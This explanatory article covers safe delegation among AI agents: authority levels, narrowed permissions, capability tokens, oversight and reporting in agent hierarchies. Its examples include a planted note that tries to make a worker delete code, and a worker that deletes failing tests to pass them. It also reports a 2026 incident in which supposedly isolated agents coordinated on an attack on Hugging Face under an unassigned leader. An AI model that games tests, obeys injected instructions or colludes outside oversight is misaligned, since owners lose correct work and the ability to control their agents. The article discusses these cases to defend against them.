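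The three researchers work at Google DeepMind and published their framework in February 2026. They draw on studies of human organisations and on computer security. They report no experiment, so the ideas below from their paper are proposals rather than findings.

### Whose instructions count

The rules set by the model's developer partly determine whether the invoice worker may refuse an order to use euros. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. The highest level is root rules, which nobody can override, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the developer who built the application, instructions from the user, and guidelines that the context can override. Messages from tools, text that a user quotes, and the model's own earlier messages have no authority.

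This list has no separate level for other agents. The application labels each message with a role, and the role determines the message's authority. If the application delivers the orchestrator's brief as a user message, the worker should treat it as a user's instruction even though a model wrote it, which the worker may have no way of knowing.

OpenAI allows a model to disregard an instruction that conflicts with a higher one or that it suspects is a mistake. A worker with good reason to think the shop uses cents would therefore not have to obey an order to use euros. It should still report the conflict, because if it used cents without saying so, the orchestrator would keep planning for euros.

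A worker's report usually returns to the orchestrator as tool output, so it carries no authority by default. If the report ends with "now delete the old price folder", the orchestrator should treat that as a suggestion. The user can change this default, for instance by telling the orchestrator to follow the instructions in the project's style guide. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 clarification that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 revisions to the rules mention smaller edits but no change to the order of authority.

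Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a Claude model that directs subagents acts as their operator (a business that builds on Claude) or user, so its briefs count as instructions and what the subagents send back counts as information. The constitution also covers approvals relayed through another agent. If an orchestrator without the authority to approve a payment tells a worker that the payment is approved, the worker should treat this as a report that someone approved it, which it may need to check.

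The two companies reach similar arrangements, in which instructions go down the chain and information comes back up. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully match its specification. In September 2025 OpenAI added that an agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user, including which actions and costs are acceptable. An owner who wants to be sure of such limits needs software that enforces them whatever the model does.

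### A smaller permission at every step

Suppose the owner gives the orchestrator a $50 budget and access to one repository, which holds the shop's code. The orchestrator asks a worker to find out how the code calculates tax on invoices, and gives it read access to the invoices folder, $5 and one hour. Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation, meaning that an agent passes on only the permissions the subtask requires. The table compares this with a worker that inherits everything.

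| | Narrow permission | Inherited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | invoices folder | whole repository |
| Can change | nothing | any file |
| Can spend | 5 dollars | 50 dollars |
| Ends | after one hour | when someone withdraws it |

Suppose an attacker plants a note in the invoices folder instructing any agent that reads it to delete the price code, and the worker tries to comply. The repository rejects the request if the worker has only read access to one folder, but accepts it if the worker has inherited all permissions, because the credentials are valid. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider without authority tricks a program that has it into using it on the outsider's behalf.

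Inheritance also causes trouble without an attacker. If ten workers can each spend the whole 50 dollars, one that gets stuck in a loop of paid searches can leave the other nine with nothing. And if every worker uses the orchestrator's credentials, all their changes appear under the orchestrator's name in the repository's log, which makes it hard to find out which worker broke the invoices.

The narrow permission doesn't remove every risk. A read-only worker can still leak what it has read if it has access to the web. It can also copy the planted note into its report. The orchestrator may then act on the note with its own, wider permissions, so it still matters that worker reports carry no authority.

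Some products let workers inherit broad authority. OpenAI's beta multi-agent feature, for example, lets a root agent create a tree of subagents that share its model and tools. A developer can choose only tools that are safe for every subagent, or enforce narrower limits in the code behind the tools. Tomašev and colleagues find a similar gap in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. It gives a caller full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to pass on read access alone.

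### A token that can only shrink

To fill this gap, Tomašev and colleagues suggest Delegation Capability Tokens. In their example, a token gives read-only access to a single project folder on a shared drive. They would base them on macaroons, a 2014 token design that lets any holder add restrictions but lets nobody remove them.

The mechanism uses a one-way function $F$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The repository has a secret key $k$. It gives the orchestrator a token with a label and the signature $s_0 = F(k, \text{label})$. To restrict the token, the orchestrator writes the condition $c_1$, "invoices folder, read only, until 3 p.m.", and computes

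$$s_1 = F(s_0, c_1)$$

It then sends the worker the label, the condition and $s_1$, but not $s_0$. When the worker presents the token, the repository repeats both calculations from its own key and checks that the result matches $s_1$ and that the request meets the condition. To remove the condition, the worker would need $s_0$, which it cannot calculate from $s_1$. It can add a condition $c_2$, such as "tax file only", and pass the result $s_2 = F(s_1, c_2)$ to a helper. All the conditions still apply, so a helper that gets its token at 2:40 p.m. has 20 minutes, even if the worker promised it an hour.

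The orchestrator doesn't have to contact the repository to create these tokens, which is convenient when it starts dozens of workers. But a basic token works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use a stolen copy until it expires. Tomašev and colleagues also mention Biscuits, a related design that uses public-key signatures so that a service can check a token without holding the secret key that created it.

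A budget also needs a running total, because spending adds up in a way that reading does not. If an orchestrator with a limit of 50 dollars gives eleven workers 5 dollars each, every grant is within the limit, but the total is 55. A worker could also copy its token for two helpers, and the three of them could spend 15 dollars. The payment service therefore has to track the total spent under each grant and everything derived from it. Tomašev and colleagues point to AP2, a protocol in which a signed mandate authorises an agent to spend money on someone's behalf. The mandate caps the possible loss, but AP2 cannot check whether the work was any good.

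They would also limit which permissions an agent may pass on. The owner could let the orchestrator pay for searches but not let it give that power to workers, since an agent may use a permission well without being a good judge of who else should have it. If a worker begins to behave suspiciously, the system should cancel its tokens and any it has passed on.

### How much freedom to give

Permissions limit what a worker can do, but within those limits the orchestrator can leave the worker alone or check each step. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics that bear on this choice, including cost, duration and data sensitivity. The two that matter most for how much freedom a worker should get are verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects). The table applies these criteria to the web shop.

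| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Correct the invoice code: let the worker finish, then run the tests | Refund an order: compare the amount with the order before paying |
| Hard to check | Draft a product description: let the worker write, and have a person read it before publication | Email all customers about new terms: have a person approve the text and the list |

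The criteria also determine how to respond to a failure. If a worker fails at a reversible task, the orchestrator can give the task to another worker without asking anybody. If the task is critical and irreversible, the orchestrator should stop or bring in a person.

When a result is too hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing the task further until each part has a reliable test. More parts also create more chances for a mismatch like the one between cents and euros, so the combined result still needs its own test.

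Negotiating terms, issuing tokens and checking results would take more time and money than a small task such as correcting a spelling mistake. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a minimum level of complexity, below which an agent does the task itself or delegates it without these precautions.

### Overloaded managers and silent workers

Tomašev and colleagues take three further ideas from research on human organisations. One is span of control, the number of workers that one manager can direct effectively. If an orchestrator needs three minutes to check a report and each worker sends one every half hour, it can keep up with at most ten workers, which leaves it no time for anything else. People have the same limit. If twenty workers each ask the owner for permission ten times a day, and each request takes two minutes to consider, the owner needs six hours and forty minutes a day. Someone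 with that workload soon starts to approve requests without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a system to interrupt people only when a task is critical or something unexpected happens. They note that the right span varies with the task and don't propose a number.

An authority gradient is a large difference in rank, experience or ability that hinders communication. The term comes from aviation, where a junior pilot may not dare to correct a captain. In a group of language models, a strong orchestrator may leave essential details out of its brief to a weaker worker, as if the worker already had them. The worker, which has learned to follow instructions and please whoever gives them, may carry out the brief even when there is reason to doubt it.

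*Intelligent AI Delegation* is not quite consistent about authority gradients. It recommends steeper ones for irreversible tasks, although those are the tasks where a worker's unspoken doubt could do the most harm. An orchestrator can avoid the conflict by keeping the final decision to itself while still inviting criticism, such as by asking every worker involved with the customer email to look for reasons not to send it.

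The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current models, which comply with anything within them. An order to use euros, for example, can be harmless in general but wrong for the case at hand. In a longer chain, more agents can object, but this helps only if they do. Suppose a mistaken order passes through three agents, and each independently questions it with a probability of 0.2. The order gets through with a probability of $0.8^3$, or 51%. If the agents are copies of one model and all overlook the same thing, the probability is closer to 80%.

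As a remedy, the paper proposes making agents recognise when an order is ambiguous enough to query. It does not explain how to train them to do this, and too many queries would overload the manager again.

### Who answers for the result

If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, A has no agreement with C and may not know that C exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B answer to A for everything, including C's part. B checks C's work and passes its result to A with signed statements about the checks. A then examines B's own work and whether B properly checked C's. If C's mistake causes a loss, A claims against B, and B can claim against C.

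In a long chain, the person at the top can't realistically examine every agent further down. The framework therefore includes points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person for new authority. Tomašev and colleagues call these points liability firebreaks. They also warn against adding a person with no real control over the outcome to a chain just to take the blame.

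This scheme suits agents that belong to different companies, which can sign contracts and pay damages. It makes less difference in the web shop, where the orchestrator and all its workers act for one owner. If a worker charges a customer the wrong amount, a claim by the orchestrator against the worker would only move the loss between two of the owner's programs. The owner can instead use a record of who delegated what to whom, with which permissions, to find the mistake and stop it from happening again.

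The signed statements are also limited as evidence, because B's signature proves that B reported a successful check, but not that it ran one. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, has no standard place to attach proof, so an agent's claim that it completed a task can be accepted without verification. They suggest adding a field that specifies before work starts what evidence is required, such as a signed log from an independent test program. A worker that cannot supply it would have to decline the task.

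### Reports that reach the top

The owner has to learn of a problem before holding agents to account for it. In 2020, Critch and Krueger proposed several research directions for hierarchies of AI systems, including ways to keep reports at every level readable by people. If agents report to one another in a private code or in long strings of numbers, a person can examine the final result but not find out where it went wrong.

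If each manager reads five such reports, three levels cover $5^3 = 125$ workers. But a problem that one worker notices has to get through three levels, as the worker, its manager and that manager's manager must each include it in a report. If each does so with a probability of 0.9, it reaches the top with a probability of

$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

More than a quarter of the problems are lost before they reach the top, although every agent passes on nine out of ten. For 95% to get there, each level would have to pass on more than 98%.

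A flatter hierarchy loses fewer problems between the workers and the top. If each manager oversees twelve agents, two levels cover 144 workers, and 81% of problems reach the top. But each manager has more than twice as much to read as in the three-level hierarchy. If this lowers each manager's chance of passing on a problem from 90% to below about 85%, fewer problems reach the top than with three levels.

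The calculation assumes that each level decides independently, but copies of one model may not. If they always agree about what is worth reporting, more problems reach the top (90%), but the remaining 10% could all be of one kind that no agent ever reports. The person at the top would not find these by reading more reports and would have to inspect some of the work directly.

Critch and Krueger also proposed having people oversee a hierarchy at several levels, which they called "hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning". In the same model, suppose people check the work at each of the three levels and catch half of the problems that the agents would have left out. Each level then passes on 95% of problems instead of 90%, and 86% reach the top. However, people would have to check 155 agents. If they check only the five managers nearest the top, 77% of problems reach the top, compared with 73%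 without any checks. The 90% rate behind these figures is invented, since no experiment has measured how often such reports leave out a problem, and the true rate probably varies a great deal between tasks.

### Passing on the purpose

The owner learns from reports what has happened, but workers also need to know what the owner wants. Critch and Krueger propose a principle they call inheritance, under which an AI system that is created or directed by another should serve the purpose that people gave the original system.

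A permission alone does not pass on the purpose of a task. Suppose the orchestrator tells a worker to make the invoice tests pass and lets it edit the invoices folder, which contains the tests. The worker can delete the tests that fail. It has obeyed the brief and stayed within its permission, but nobody now checks the owner's invoices. A worker that had also inherited the purpose, to send customers correct invoices, would have a reason to keep the tests. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should similarly respect the implied intent of a higher-level instruction as well as its wording.

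A worker has to know the purpose of a task to serve it, so the orchestrator must include the purpose in the brief. This conflicts with the principle of telling each worker only what it needs. If the task is meant to prepare the secret sale of the web shop, the owner may not want a worker running on another company's computers to know that. The purpose can also lapse before the work is finished. If the owner drops the plan to sell abroad, the order to stop has to reach every worker and every helper that a worker has started. An expiry time provides some protection, because forgotten helpers lose their access after an hour even if nobody tells them to stop.

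Critch and Krueger offer these ideas as directions for research. They discuss possible harmful side effects of each one and do not guarantee that any will be helpful. For the hierarchies they have in mind, it would also be useful to know that control actually follows the official chain of command.

### A chain of command that nobody assigned

Agents can form a hierarchy of their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent that nobody had put in charge sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. As a result, 9 of 30 randomly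 chosen agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to that one agent.

No one had passed permission down that chain, and no agent reported up it to a person. An owner who monitors only the links between an orchestrator and its workers could miss such a group, so limits on what each agent can reach must also cover whom it can contact.
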